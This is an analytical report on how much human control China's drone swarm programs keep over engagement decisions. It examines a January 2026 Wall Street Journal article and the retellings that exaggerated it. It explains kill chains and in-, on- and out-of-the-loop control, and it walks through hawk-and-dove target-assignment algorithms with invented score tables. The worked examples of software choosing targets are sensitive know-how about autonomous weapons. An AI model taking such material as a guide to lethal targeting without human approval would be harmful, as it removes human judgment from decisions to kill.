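# Human control over lethal decisions in China's drone swarm programs

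## What the January 2026 report said, and the terms needed to judge it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are developing drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate and divide tasks among themselves so that no pilot has to steer each one. Some of these drones carry weapons, so either a person or software must decide whether a swarm attacks a particular target at a particular moment. This is the engagement decision, and public sources do not make it obvious how much of it the PLA means to leave to software. The question drew fresh attention in January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an article by its reporter Josh Chin about Chinese military researchers who model swarms on hawks, coyotes and other animals.

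### The article and its sources

The article went online on 24 January under the headline "China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes", according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET researcher Sam Bresnick spoke to Chin for the article. It ran on the front page of the printed paper on 26 January, and the Hoover Institution lists it under that date. Chin drew mainly on patent filings, university papers and tenders (military notices asking companies to supply something), but also used state media reports and interviews.

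Chin's central claim is about the PLA's ambition. *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), a post on the blog Brane Space that retold his article, quotes him as writing that the PLA is "intensely focused" on using AI to deploy swarms of drones, robot dogs and other autonomous systems that "could overwhelm enemies or erect impenetrable defenses with minimal human input". He supports this with at least 930 Chinese patent filings on swarm intelligence since 2022, a test in which "hawk" drones hunted "dove" drones, a 2024 text by Chinese military theorists who expect swarms to become the main way of fighting, and hardware that China has already shown in public, such as a truck that launches dozens of drones and the armed robot "wolves" of the September 2025 parade.

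Chin also wrote that actual use of the technology is "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy". The remark before it is about militaries' worldwide interest in self-teaching AI of the kind behind ChatGPT, so this is a caution about the whole field, not a finding about the PLA. Two narrower cautions apply directly to China. Current swarms depend almost entirely on radio links between the drones, which an enemy can easily jam. According to another retelling, Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, the main difficulty is getting the algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat.

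The documents themselves also need careful reading, because they are good evidence of what people in and around the PLA want but much weaker evidence of what a PLA unit can do, or of the rules under which it would do it. An inventor can file a patent without building the invention. A university paper may report only a simulation, and a tender describes something the buyer does not have yet and may never get. By Brane Space's account, the plans that CSET obtained include an unmanned ground vehicle that would burst eardrums with sound at 400 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, and an ordinary sound wave in air cannot get much past 194 decibels, so if the blog copied the figure correctly, somebody in the Chinese military asked for something physically impossible.

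### What makes a group of drones a swarm

When ten pilots fly ten drones, each pilot watches one camera. If two of them spot the same tank, they have to talk to each other to avoid wasting a second drone on it. A pilot who loses the radio link can no longer use that drone in the fight.

In a swarm the drones do this work among themselves. Each one flies itself, sends its position and sensor readings to its neighbours, and corrects its course by simple rules, such as keeping a minimum distance, matching its neighbours' heading and staying near the group. The drones can assign tasks in a similar way. When a new point of interest comes up, each drone computes how quickly it could get there, and the one with the shortest time takes the job. If it crashes, the drone with the next shortest time replaces it. One person can then give the whole group a single order, such as to search an area.

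This is why engineers look to animals. A flock or a pack coordinates without one member directing the rest, and the rules that seem to produce this behaviour are often simple enough to program. Chinese researchers have adjusted algorithms to imitate ants, sheep, coyotes and whales, according to Inbox.lv's summary of Chin's article.

Chinese industry describes swarms in similar terms. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported a definition from a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned maker of defence electronics. The institute defines a swarm as "an intelligent cluster combat system driven by collective emergence", which builds on "autonomous single-node control". In plainer words, every drone controls itself, and the group's behaviour arises from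 exchanges between the drones. A light show in which a thousand drones follow precomputed routes is not a swarm in this sense. The institute also warned against mistaking the spectacle of hundreds of drones flying together for effectiveness in combat.

CETC's definition does not mention an operator, but that does not mean Chinese swarms attack without one. Coordination is separate from attack, since drones can divide a search area among themselves without releasing a weapon.

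### The steps of an attack

Military planners break an attack into a sequence of steps called a kill chain. The usual American version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) illustrates the sequence with an air strike in the Iraq war. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders sent a B-1 bomber there at 2:48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater.

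To find is to detect a possible target, here through the reported sighting. To fix is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. To track is to follow it as it moves. In the target step, people choose a weapon, check the attack against their orders and the law of armed conflict, and approve or refuse it. To engage is to release the weapon, and to assess is to check its effect. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual on targeting, uses the same names for the steps of "dynamic targeting", meaning attacks on targets that turn up too late to include in a prepared plan. A swarm that hunts for moving vehicles would be doing dynamic targeting.

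The engagement decision is part of the target step. In Baghdad, people made that decision using information that was at most an hour old. The attack did not kill Saddam, whom US troops captured that December.

Software can take over any one of the six steps and leave the others to people. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore want anyone who labels a weapon autonomous to state which of its functions are autonomous. The find step alone can include gathering data, assessing the data and flagging an object as hostile, and software might do one or all of these. Lundgren and Wood see little trouble in letting software track a target that a person has identified from their own knowledge of the situation. They are much more worried about software finding a target and handing it to a person to track, probably because that person starts from the software's judgment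 of what the object is, which is the hardest question.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common vocabulary for the human role comes from control engineering, where a loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machine. Human Rights Watch applied it to weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, and one example can illustrate all three of its terms. Suppose a swarm of twelve drones searches a valley road for mobile missile launchers, and the software in one drone classifies a long truck, which may be a water tanker, as a launcher.

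With a human *in* the loop, the drone can deliver force "only with a human command", a phrase *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes from the 2012 report. The drone sends the operator a picture and a position and keeps circling. If the operator hesitates or jamming cuts the link, the drone does not strike the tanker.

With a human *on* the loop, the drone signals that it will attack in twenty seconds, and the operator can cancel. Hesitation now leads to the truck's destruction instead of preventing it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone attacks or aborts, depending on which the engineers made the default.

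When a human is *out* of the loop, the operator chooses the road and the type of target before launch and cannot call the drones back. The operator learns of the attack afterwards, if at all. DiNapoli describes humans as entirely absent in this case. That slightly overstates it, because a person still chose the road and launched the swarm.

Jamming stops the attack under the first of the three arrangements, may or may not stop it under the second, and makes no difference under the third. Commanders who expect to lose their radio links therefore have a military reason to move from the first arrangement toward the third, whatever they think of the ethics.

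The boundaries between the terms are also less clear than they look. The 2012 definition of "out of the loop" covers weapons that work "without any human input or interaction". Chin wrote "minimal human input", which, read literally, does not describe such a weapon. But Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so weak that it hardly matters, and Chin's phrase could easily describe that. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" is broader. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it includes weapons with a human supervisor who can stop them. The Pentagon's 2023 definition still includes them. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact about a swarm and still disagree on whether it is autonomous.

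Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would stop using the term "loop" altogether for systems that make decisions. They argue that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop tells readers little about what the person does and often serves to make a product sound safe. They would instead ask what the person can see, when the person can step in, and whether stepping in changes anything. They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Most of their material is civilian and none of it measures attacks, but it is a fair warning against treating an operator's presence as proof of good judgment.

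### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners use a more demanding term, meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) calls for a treaty that would require such control over the use of force and ban weapons that operate without it. The core idea is that people must keep enough understanding, judgment and power to intervene that they remain responsible for each use of force. How much is enough, and which people must have it, is still disputed.

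One reading focuses on the operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) traces the concept to a worry that weapons might roam widely for long periods unsupervised, and defines it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. The operator must also have time to take in the information and decide. By this standard, being in the loop is not enough. If all twelve drones on the valley road request approval within the same minute, the operator has five seconds for each truck. A human command still precedes every attack, but it is doubtful that any of the twelve commands amounts to a judgment. The paper proposes replacing "control" with "command", citing a standing conflict between the benefits of autonomy and the reluctance to give up control.

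On a wider reading, many people share control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with swarms in crisis management, follows the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci in setting two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people concerned ("tracking"), and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and can answer for it ("tracing"). People and institutions must control the mission's purpose, its boundaries, any escalation and the later review, and be able to intervene where feasible, but nobody has to direct every movement of every drone.

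A swarm could pass the second test more easily than the first, since commanders, engineers and legal reviewers can all contribute before launch. But *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also requires people to control "morally significant classifications", and deciding whether the long truck is a launcher or a water tanker is surely one of them. So even under the second test, a commander who approves the mission but leaves that classification entirely to untested software has not kept meaningful control.

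### Five functions that software can take over

"Minimal human input" describes how much an operator does, but not whether the operator makes the engagement decision. An operator who draws a search area at the start of a two-hour flight and approves one attack near the end has used the controls for perhaps a minute, yet still decided on that attack. Another operator might spend the full two hours moving the swarm from valley to valley while the software selects and strikes vehicles, without deciding on any of the attacks.

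Chin's phrase could refer to any of five functions, or to all of them together.

| Function | What the software does on the valley road | Kill-chain steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Keeps each drone in the air, on course and clear of obstacles | None |
| Formation | Spaces the drones and closes the gap when one is lost | None |
| Search | Divides up the road and flags vehicles that may be launchers | Find, fix, track |
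| Target choice | Settles which vehicle to attack, and with which drone | Target |
| Firing | Starts the attack, with or without a person's approval | Engage |

Flying and keeping formation are not part of the kill chain, and a swarm can automate both completely while a person still approves every attack. Automated search affects the decision to attack more directly, because the operator sees only the vehicles that the software has flagged and labeled.

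Target choice needs the most careful reading, since engineers use such words for two different things. Software may distribute twelve drones among four launchers that an officer has already approved, which is a scheduling problem. Or it may settle which vehicles count as launchers and go after them, and then it has taken over the substance of the engagement decision. ("Choice" is shorthand in both cases. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to law or ethics, so that responsibility stays with people either way.)

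Judging any Chinese swarm project requires knowing which of the five functions its software performs without a person's approval, especially whether they include target choice, in its second meaning, and firing. Proof that a swarm flies, spaces itself and searches on its own does not show whether it also chooses targets in that sense or fires without approval.

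## How the report was retold and who responded

The Wall Street Journal's articles are paywalled, so many people who heard about the hawk drones probably did so second-hand. Within four weeks, two technology sites, a drone news site and a personal blog had retold Chin's article. The news portal Inbox.lv paraphrased it closely, and a monitor run by the OECD filed it as an incident in which AI had done harm. Several of these versions depart from Chin's wording on how much a person does and whether the weapons exist yet, both of which matter for the engagement decision.

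### From "input" to "oversight"

Chin described an aim when he wrote of the swarms, as Brane Space quotes him, that "the idea is they could" overwhelm enemies with minimal human input. Inbox.lv kept the word "idea" but changed "could" to the firmer "will be able to". That may only be a translator's choice, since the same text also renders Chin's "doves" as "pigeons".

Four days after Chin's article went online, Curry (2026) repeated its account without the hedges in *China’s Military Labs Build ‘Apex Predator’ Drones, Robot Packs*, an article for the technology site eWeek. Curry wrote that Chinese labs are developing weapons "with the capability to deploy and operate with minimal human input". Chin had presented this capability as something the PLA hopes for, but Curry described it as a feature of the weapons under development.

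The OECD monitor's entry on the story, *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior*, goes further. Its AI-written summary describes swarms "with minimal human oversight" that "are being actively tested and deployed".

Oversight is different from input. An operator on the loop who watches a swarm for two hours and never needs to cancel an attack has given almost no input but a great deal of oversight. Without that oversight, for practical purposes, nobody controls the swarm once it has launched. Chin's phrase could describe a swarm with or without oversight, but the summary's phrase fits only a swarm without it. The software probably treated the two words as synonyms, because its explanation further down the same page goes back to "minimal human input".

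### How far along the technology is

Chin had cautioned that actual use of military AI was "still in its infancy" in armed forces everywhere. In February, however, *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*, from BGR, another technology site, reported that recent PLA demonstrations, in which one soldier launched and controlled 200 drones, had led observers to speculate that Chinese swarm technologies "may be moving beyond their infancy". BGR added the South China Morning Post as a second source.

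BGR offers no evidence that the 200 drones were running the method in the hawk-and-dove patent of April 2024, but it mentions the patent and the demonstrations in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that they were. The patent concerns how defending drones pick out opponents, while the 200-drone demonstration concerned how many drones one person can launch and manage. BGR does end its article by calling the part that predator-based models will play "a matter of speculation".

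DroneXL (2026) then retold BGR's version, so its readers were three steps away from the patents. It did not mention infancy, but it warned that "real electronic warfare environments are less forgiving" than simulations and that performance in a real conflict was still uncertain. Curry's article has no comparable warning.

| Version | Human role | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chin, as quoted by Brane Space | "Minimal human input", as an idea | Military use of AI "still in its infancy" worldwide |
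| Inbox.lv | "Minimal human involvement", as an idea | Hard to get the algorithms working on real drones |
| Curry | "Minimal human input", as a capability | In development, with no caution about maturity |
| BGR | One soldier controls 200 drones | "May be moving beyond their infancy" |
| DroneXL | No statement about operators | Performance in real conflict uncertain |
| OECD | "Minimal human oversight" | "Actively tested and deployed" |

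Headlines also made the weapons seem further along, starting with the newspaper's own. According to Brane Space, the printed article was headlined "China Plots AI-Driven Military", which puts the weapons in the future. The online headline described China as training "AI-controlled weapons", which implies it already had them. In eWeek's headline, the labs "build" the drones. Brane Space's own headline describes China as "perfecting" them, though the post quotes the caution about infancy in full.

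### How research turned into weapons

Smaller details also changed, mostly in ways that made the research sound more like a finished weapon. The clearest example is the role of the hawks. Inbox.lv's paraphrase describes them as defensive drones that learn to destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, while the attackers imitate doves to get past them. BGR also describes the hawks as defenders, but DroneXL states that the hawk's pursuit and strike pattern "trained the attack drones".

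This change matters for the question of human control. A drone that intercepts other uncrewed drones destroys machines, and navies have for decades used guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly. A drone that attacks vehicles or soldiers raises harder questions about how to distinguish civilians and who answers for deaths. Curry made a similar change by describing machines that meet "enemy units" and set about "identifying and targeting weaker adversaries". A unit normally includes people, but the hawks' opponents in the original test were five drones.

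DroneXL also describes that 5.3-second test as "controlled testing". Most readers would take this to mean that real aircraft flew over a test range, though the same article later refers to "simulated hawks". Brane Space says the Chinese work simulated clashes between swarms but also involved "using actual hawks" to see how they select prey.

The account of the robot wolves changed in a similar way. Inbox.lv reported that their manufacturer, the state-owned China South Industries Group, told state media it was working on ways to combine wolf packs with aerial swarms. BGR described the wolves as already "designed to be deployed in concert with aerial swarms". DroneXL described hawks in the air and wolves on the ground, with "networked intelligence binding them together". Neither BGR nor DroneXL offered new evidence that the planned joint system existed.

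A remark about the eyes of eagles and fruit flies also changed as it was retold. Duan Haibin, the professor who led the hawk-and-dove work, told a drone conference in Beijing that Chinese researchers were trying to mimic these eyes to help drones perceive their surroundings. BGR reported that researchers at Beihang University, where the hawk-and-dove work took place, had trained AI systems to mimic them. DroneXL added that eagles offer "precision targeting at long range". Duan's remark, as Inbox.lv reports it, did not mention targeting, and perception belongs to the find and track steps of the kill chain.

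Curry's most consequential change was to merge the Beihang test with two drone systems, Swarm I and Swarm II. He writes that the systems' behaviour can shift with the mission, so that they "identify vulnerable targets in one scenario" and hide in another. The hawks in the Beihang test did pick out vulnerable targets, but Curry cites nothing to show that anyone has installed such an algorithm on either system. He also writes that these swarms should keep operating on their own when an enemy jams their communications, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about jamming in Chin's article. A designer may well intend a swarm to survive jamming, but that doesn't show that it can.

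BGR compared the 930 Chinese patent filings with "only 60 by U.S. engineers", and DroneXL repeated the comparison. The 60 were filings published in the United States, and at least ten came from Chinese organisations, so Americans filed at most about 50. Unlike the errors that exaggerated the threat, this one made China's lead look slightly smaller than it is, which suggests haste more than a wish to alarm.

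### The OECD monitor's classification

The OECD entry deserves more attention than the trade press coverage because researchers and officials may use such a database to count harms. The monitor sorts news stories into incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. AI software writes the summary and the reasons for the classification. The page carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. A claim that the OECD has found these swarms in service would therefore misstate both the source and the facts.

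Chin reported tests, so "tested" has some basis, but nothing in the parts of his article that Brane Space and Inbox.lv reproduce supports "deployed". The software may have taken that word from Chin's sentence about the PLA's wish to harness AI "to deploy swarms of drones", which describes a goal rather than something that had happened, but this is only a guess.

The case for calling the story an incident is even weaker. The entry identifies nobody hurt by the weapons and says that some of the systems are still in development or procurement. It argues that demonstrations and active pursuit of the weapons imply "realized or imminent harm", but the hazard category is meant for harm that has not happened yet.

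The monitor had handled very similar stories differently only months before. The OECD's *China Unveils Armed AI Robotic 'Wolves' for Battlefield Use* (2025) covers the same kind of machine as Chin's article. The monitor's software labelled it a "hazard" on the grounds that the robots could recognise targets and shoot precisely but no actual harm had been reported. The software gave the same label to the OECD's *China Unveils AI-Enabled Jiu Tian Drone Mothership for Autonomous Swarm Warfare* (2025), about a large aircraft that releases smaller drones, because the aircraft was still a prototype. A third entry, the OECD's *China Simulates AI-Enabled Drone Swarm to Jam Starlink in Taiwan Conflict Scenario* (2025), covers a Chinese simulation in which 1,000 to 2,000 drones with jammers cut Taiwan off from Starlink's satellites. According to its summary, "no actual incident has occurred".

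Chin's article describes a hazard rather than an incident, if judged by the reasoning in the wolf and mothership entries. Anyone who uses the monitor to count incidents of harm from military AI will currently include this newspaper article about patents, tenders and demonstrations.

### What the analysts said

The specialists whom Chin consulted were more careful than most of the people who retold his article. Sam Bresnick of CSET spoke mainly about ambition. By Brane Space's account, he called this kind of warfare a "fever dream" of the Chinese military for decades. He also explained that the tenders are meant to find out whether some company can "deliver this kind of thing", so that the military can then produce it at scale. This counts against describing the items in those tenders as "deployed".

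Bresnick had already studied China's military AI ambitions and the obstacles to them in a June 2024 CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The report describes how people around the PLA expect AI to help China catch up with or surpass American military power. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called "intelligentization" a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The term refers to the shift toward warfare in which AI and unmanned systems play the leading part. Such confidence explains why the PLA funds swarm research, but it offers little evidence of whether the research has succeeded.

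Inbox.lv attributed the article's caution about moving the algorithms onto real drones to Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University who specialises in autonomous systems. The move would probably be difficult because a simulation can give each hawk the exact position of every dove, while a real hawk has to spot a small grey aircraft against a grey sky with a vibrating camera, and messages from its neighbours may arrive late or not at all. Bradley's point is about performance and doesn't address who would approve an attack, but commanders who doubt that software can recognise a target have a good reason to keep a person checking it.

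Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote a CNAS study with Molly Campbell before Chin's article appeared. In the study, which Breaking Defense reported on, they wrote that the PLA is developing more autonomous drones and "acquiring them at scale", and that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan to massed Chinese drone attacks unless it builds up large stocks of better defences. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that she would prioritise modified ammunition against smaller swarms, high-power microwaves against larger ones, and wider use of machine learning.

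Her warning would hold even if Chinese officers approved every target, because a thousand cheap drones flying to coordinates that a person chose would use up the defenders' ammunition just as fast as a thousand drones that selected their own targets. The warning is good evidence that swarms are dangerous, but it is no evidence about whether people or drones make the decision to attack.

The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, made a stronger claim about that decision in an article on autonomous urban warfare, which was not a retelling of Chin's. CSET's short notice of the article, also titled *Machines in the Alleyways*, describes its subject as PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan. According to the notice, the PLA "seeks to delegate battlefield decision-making to AI", which would allow strikes with minimal human oversight.

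This is the OECD summary's phrase again, but here it describes a goal. The claim also goes beyond Chin's, because "strikes" and "decision-making" suggest choosing targets and firing, while Chin's "minimal human input" could refer to flying or searching. Those functions are also hardest to hand over in cities, where civilians and fighters share the same streets and overhead cameras capture little of what happens indoors. The goal is therefore worth taking seriously as a sign of where some of the research is heading, but it does not establish that any unit can do this or that the PLA has decided to permit it.

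In *‘AI is the key to global power status’*, a June article for Euronews, Desmarais (2026) reported that outside experts still found it hard to judge how far China had got with military AI, even though it had shown autonomous drones and robot dogs in public.

### Official reactions

None of the five press and blog retellings quotes a reply to Chin's article from China's defence ministry, foreign ministry or embassy in Washington. They also quote no reply from Taiwan's government, the Pentagon or a member of Congress. This is weak evidence that nobody replied, because a spokesperson could have answered a question at a routine briefing without any of these outlets reporting it.

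Several official statements and actions from the same period could be mistaken for replies. According to Brane Space, Chin's article ends by saying that the Pentagon is "striving to close the gap with China" and has a new long-range attack drone that costs $35,000. The blog took this as proof that Washington was treating the threat seriously, but the remark is part of the article, so it cannot be a reaction to it.

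Asia Society (2026) noted that the PLA had been publicising its training with and against drones, including state television footage of a navy unit on 4 January, almost three weeks before Chin's article. China's diplomats formed their position on autonomous weapons in treaty talks that began long before the article.

The most useful Chinese statement came in September 2026 from the research institute of CETC, the state-owned defence electronics company. Liang reported in the Global Times that the institute wrote that China is speeding up its move from "isolated experiments and small-scale demonstrations" to systematic deployment and large-scale application. This was a general assessment of the field, not a reply to Chin. CETC has commercial reasons to make Chinese swarms sound mature, but its institute was still describing a transition eight months after the OECD summary called them deployed.

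The institute also listed five capabilities for judging whether a swarm is useful in battle. One is "planning and decision-making", which could mean dividing a search area among the drones or selecting what to attack.

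## What the hawk and dove drones decide in patents and simulations

The hawk-and-dove work at Beihang University in Beijing comes closer than any other research in Chin's article to software that chooses what to attack. Inbox.lv reports that the defending hawks target the most vulnerable incoming aircraft and that, in a test of five against five, they destroyed every dove in 5.3 seconds.

### Duan Haibin's birds and wolves

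Duan Haibin, who led this work, had been using birds of prey as a model for years. In *Flight Verification of Multiple UAVs Collaborative Air Combat*, Duan, Huo and Fan (2018) analysed how Harris's hawks hunt in groups, which most raptors don't do. They turned this behaviour into rules for drones and tested the rules in outdoor flights. Fan worked at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs fighter jets for the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China, so the arms industry was involved in the research from early on.

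Duan and his colleagues had a similar patent more than three years before April 2024, when BGR says the hawk-and-dove method was "first patented". Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021) pits 50 drones against 50. The blue team searches for the red team's base and strikes it, while the red team tries to intercept. Another Beihang patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster confrontation control method* (2021), takes its rules from competition within flocks of pigeons. (The Chinese word *ge* covers both doves and pigeons, so translations vary.) *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster air combat method based on wolf roundup behavior*, by Huo, Yu and colleagues, uses wolves instead. Duan is one of the twelve inventors on that patent.

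### Whether anything flew

The retellings of Chin's article leave unclear whether the five-on-five test used real aircraft, but related research strongly suggests it was a simulation. The worked example in Beihang University's 2021 hawk patent ran in MATLAB, a program for numerical calculation, on a computer with a laptop processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), a journal paper from Beihang and the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, models each drone with equations for its three-dimensional position and its rotation about three axes. *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* (2024), which the same two institutions published a month after the April patent, reports comparative simulations.

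Duan's group has also tested its methods on real drones. In the 2018 flights, the drones had to settle onto planned trajectories at constant speed, from which they would strike enemy drones. Duan and colleagues concluded that the method was feasible and effective. The flights are good evidence that hawk-like rules can steer aircraft outdoors, but the later 5.3-second result did not come from a flight test.

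It is also unclear what counted as destroying a dove. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics* scores its method by win rate, number of "captures" and time taken. In mathematical pursuit games, a capture normally means coming within a set distance of the target. If the five-on-five test used the same definition, a hawk "destroyed" a dove by getting close enough, with no chance of a warhead failing or a net missing.

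Games of this kind also tend to assume perfect sensing, which adds to the difficulty Bradley saw in moving such algorithms onto real aircraft. In *非完全信息下无人机集群对抗研究综述*, the Chinese researchers Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on swarms that fight with incomplete information. They rank such combat among the problems that demand the most coordination and intelligence from a swarm, because the situation changes quickly and the drones can perceive only part of it.

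Some newer work addresses this problem directly. In June, DroneXL (2026) reported that a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University had built a swarm meant to keep hunting after an enemy jams its radios and blinds its cameras. In a May paper in China's leading aeronautics journal, the team claims a 100% kill rate in simulation. DroneXL rightly advises "heavy skepticism" about that number, since the simulated opponents may have been too easy.

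The aim of that project matters more to the question of human control than its score, because a swarm that keeps attacking while its radios are jammed has no human in or on the loop. The simulation shows that some Chinese researchers are designing for that situation, but not that the swarm would work.

### How a rule turns observations into a target

The published methods use more elaborate mathematics, but a small table can explain the principle. Suppose two hawks face three doves. The software uses its data on each dove to score every pairing by how good a target that dove would be for that hawk. The numbers here are invented.

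| | Dove A | Dove B | Dove C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Hawk 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

If each hawk chased its highest-scoring dove, both would chase dove A and neither would stop the other two. A swarm can avoid this by comparing the total scores of different pairings. Sending hawk 1 after B and hawk 2 after A gives 7 + 8 = 15 points, while the next best combination, hawk 1 after A and hawk 2 after C, gives 13. Hawk 1 therefore chases B, even though it could catch A most easily. As the doves move, the software can recompute the scores and change the pairings mid-chase.

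The result depends on what earns points. Suppose an engineer adds six points for the dove nearest the base, and that dove is C. Its scores rise to 8 and 10. The best combination is now hawk 1 chasing A and hawk 2 chasing C, with 19 points, and dove B gets through. The engineer chose the six-point bonus, perhaps a year before the fight, but nobody individually selected A and C as targets.

Because real opponents also adapt, Beihang University's 2021 patent models the fight as a game. Its software fills in a payoff matrix, a table of how well each choice by one side does against each choice by the other. Suppose the hawks can guard the base or chase, and the doves can rush straight in or take a detour. Guarding stops 90% of rushes but only 30% of detours, while chasing stops 50% of rushes and 70% of detours. If the hawks always guard, the doves will soon switch to detours. If the hawks guard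 a quarter of the time and chase otherwise, they stop 60% of the doves whichever route the doves take. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and the patent's method computes one for each side.

If the drones do choose at random in flight according to those odds, a commander who approves the rule approves only the odds and cannot know in advance whether the swarm will guard or chase on a particular day.

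*Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* goes further and lets both sides steer continuously, which makes the fight a differential game. It proves that the game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the contest is about how long the doves survive, and let T(h, d) be that time when the hawks use strategy h and the doves use strategy d. At a saddle point (h₀, d₀), T(h₀, d) ≤ T(h₀, d₀) ≤ T(h, d₀) for every other h and d. The first inequality means that the doves cannot survive longer by changing their strategy, and the second means that the hawks cannot finish sooner by changing theirs. The proof holds inside the model, which leaves out real conditions such as fog and birds.

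Software can also determine which drones attack and which defend. *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (He, Huo and colleagues, 2022) uses a "situation function" to help assign these roles among uncrewed combat aircraft. If a real swarm used such a function without human approval, drones that an operator thought were defensive could become attackers within seconds.

### Where a person could step in

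Before launch, people can decide what earns points, how large an area the hawks may patrol and which kinds of aircraft count as doves. Once the software has computed a pairing, it could show "hawk 1 to B, hawk 2 to A" on a screen and wait for an officer to approve it. While the hawks are closing in, an operator with a working link could call them off.

The six steps in the summary of Beihang University's 2021 patent do not include human approval. They run from setting up the battlefield, through controlling the drones' motion and solving the game, to outputting the result. This omission is weak evidence about how the PLA would use the method, because a simulation does not need an officer's approval. The patent also describes a drone as an "unmanned platform and manned system", which seems to mean that nobody sits in the aircraft but people remain part of the system around it. The patent does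 not specify what those people would decide.

In the five-on-five test, the hawks made five kills in 5.3 seconds, an average of one every 1.06 seconds. An operator who had to approve each kill separately would have that long to look at the aircraft, judge what it was, consider whether to attack it and press a button. Most people can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but they already know what the light means. The chases probably overlapped, since five hawks can pursue five doves at once, so an operator might have had most of the 5.3 seconds to consider all five targets together. That would be long enough to approve a list of targets but hardly long enough to check it. Researchers have studied, with real operators, how many drones one person can manage at a slower pace.

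Cancelling an attack would not work much better. At the average pace, an operator who took three seconds to notice a mistake would lose two doves before sending the order and perhaps a third before it arrived.

However, the test probably began with the two sides already close together. Two drones flying straight at each other at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) each close a gap of 212 metres in 5.3 seconds. Unless the simulated drones were much faster, the two sides started within a few hundred metres of each other. In a real attack, the defenders would hope for more warning. A radar that detected the doves five kilometres away would give them 250 seconds at the same speed, which could be enough for an officer to establish that the five aircraft are hostile and release the hawks against them. The software would then only distribute targets that a person had already approved.

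So the same algorithm could operate under a human decision that covers all five doves, or under no human decision. The 5.3 seconds are too short for a person to consider and approve each dove as a target once the hawks are close.

### A sky with only enemies in it

Every column in the score table represents an enemy. There is no column for a television crew's drone, a rescue helicopter or an aircraft from the hawks' own side, and the rule only compares ways of attacking, with no option to hold fire. The software selects which dove to attack first, but whoever set up the simulation had already decided that all of them were legitimate targets.

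Xue and colleagues divide a fight between swarms into four parts: assessing the situation, inferring the opponent's intent, planning the mission and deciding on manoeuvres. The hawk-and-dove rule mostly covers the last two. A defender inferring intent might notice that an approaching drone is carrying parcels, but the test defines every dove as an attacker, so there is no intent to infer. The test therefore largely skips the identification stage of the kill chain and starts with choosing which drone should pursue each target.

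It therefore automates target choice only in the narrower sense of dividing up targets that someone has already classified. The wording of Beihang University's pigeon-flock patent suggests the same limit, since one of its steps builds a model for the "distribution" of combat targets. This is still militarily useful, but when ten uncrewed aircraft meet in an empty sky, there are no civilians to distinguish from combatants.

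The columns in the arithmetic don't have to be aircraft, though. In the 2021 hawk patent the blue drones are trying to attack a base, and a real base would have people in it. Duan and colleagues gave two purposes for swarm combat, intercepting intruders and striking an enemy's defences. Another Chinese patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster collaborative ground strike method*, applies an algorithm named after wolf packs to attacks on ground targets. If engineers used a score table for ground attacks, a water tanker that looks like a missile launcher would get a score like any other target, and the missing option to hold fire would matter a great deal.

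### What it means to train a drone on hawks

In Duan's papers, people study how hawks hunt, write down a simplified account and convert it into equations for drones. Inbox.lv and BGR both write that researchers "trained" drones or AI systems on the behaviour of animals, which to anyone familiar with ChatGPT suggests a newer method, a neural network trained on many hours of hawk footage. Curry was closer in saying that researchers had studied animals "to simulate" how drones should act. Even if the Beihang team watched live hawks, as Brane Space reported, it was probably the engineers who learned from them.

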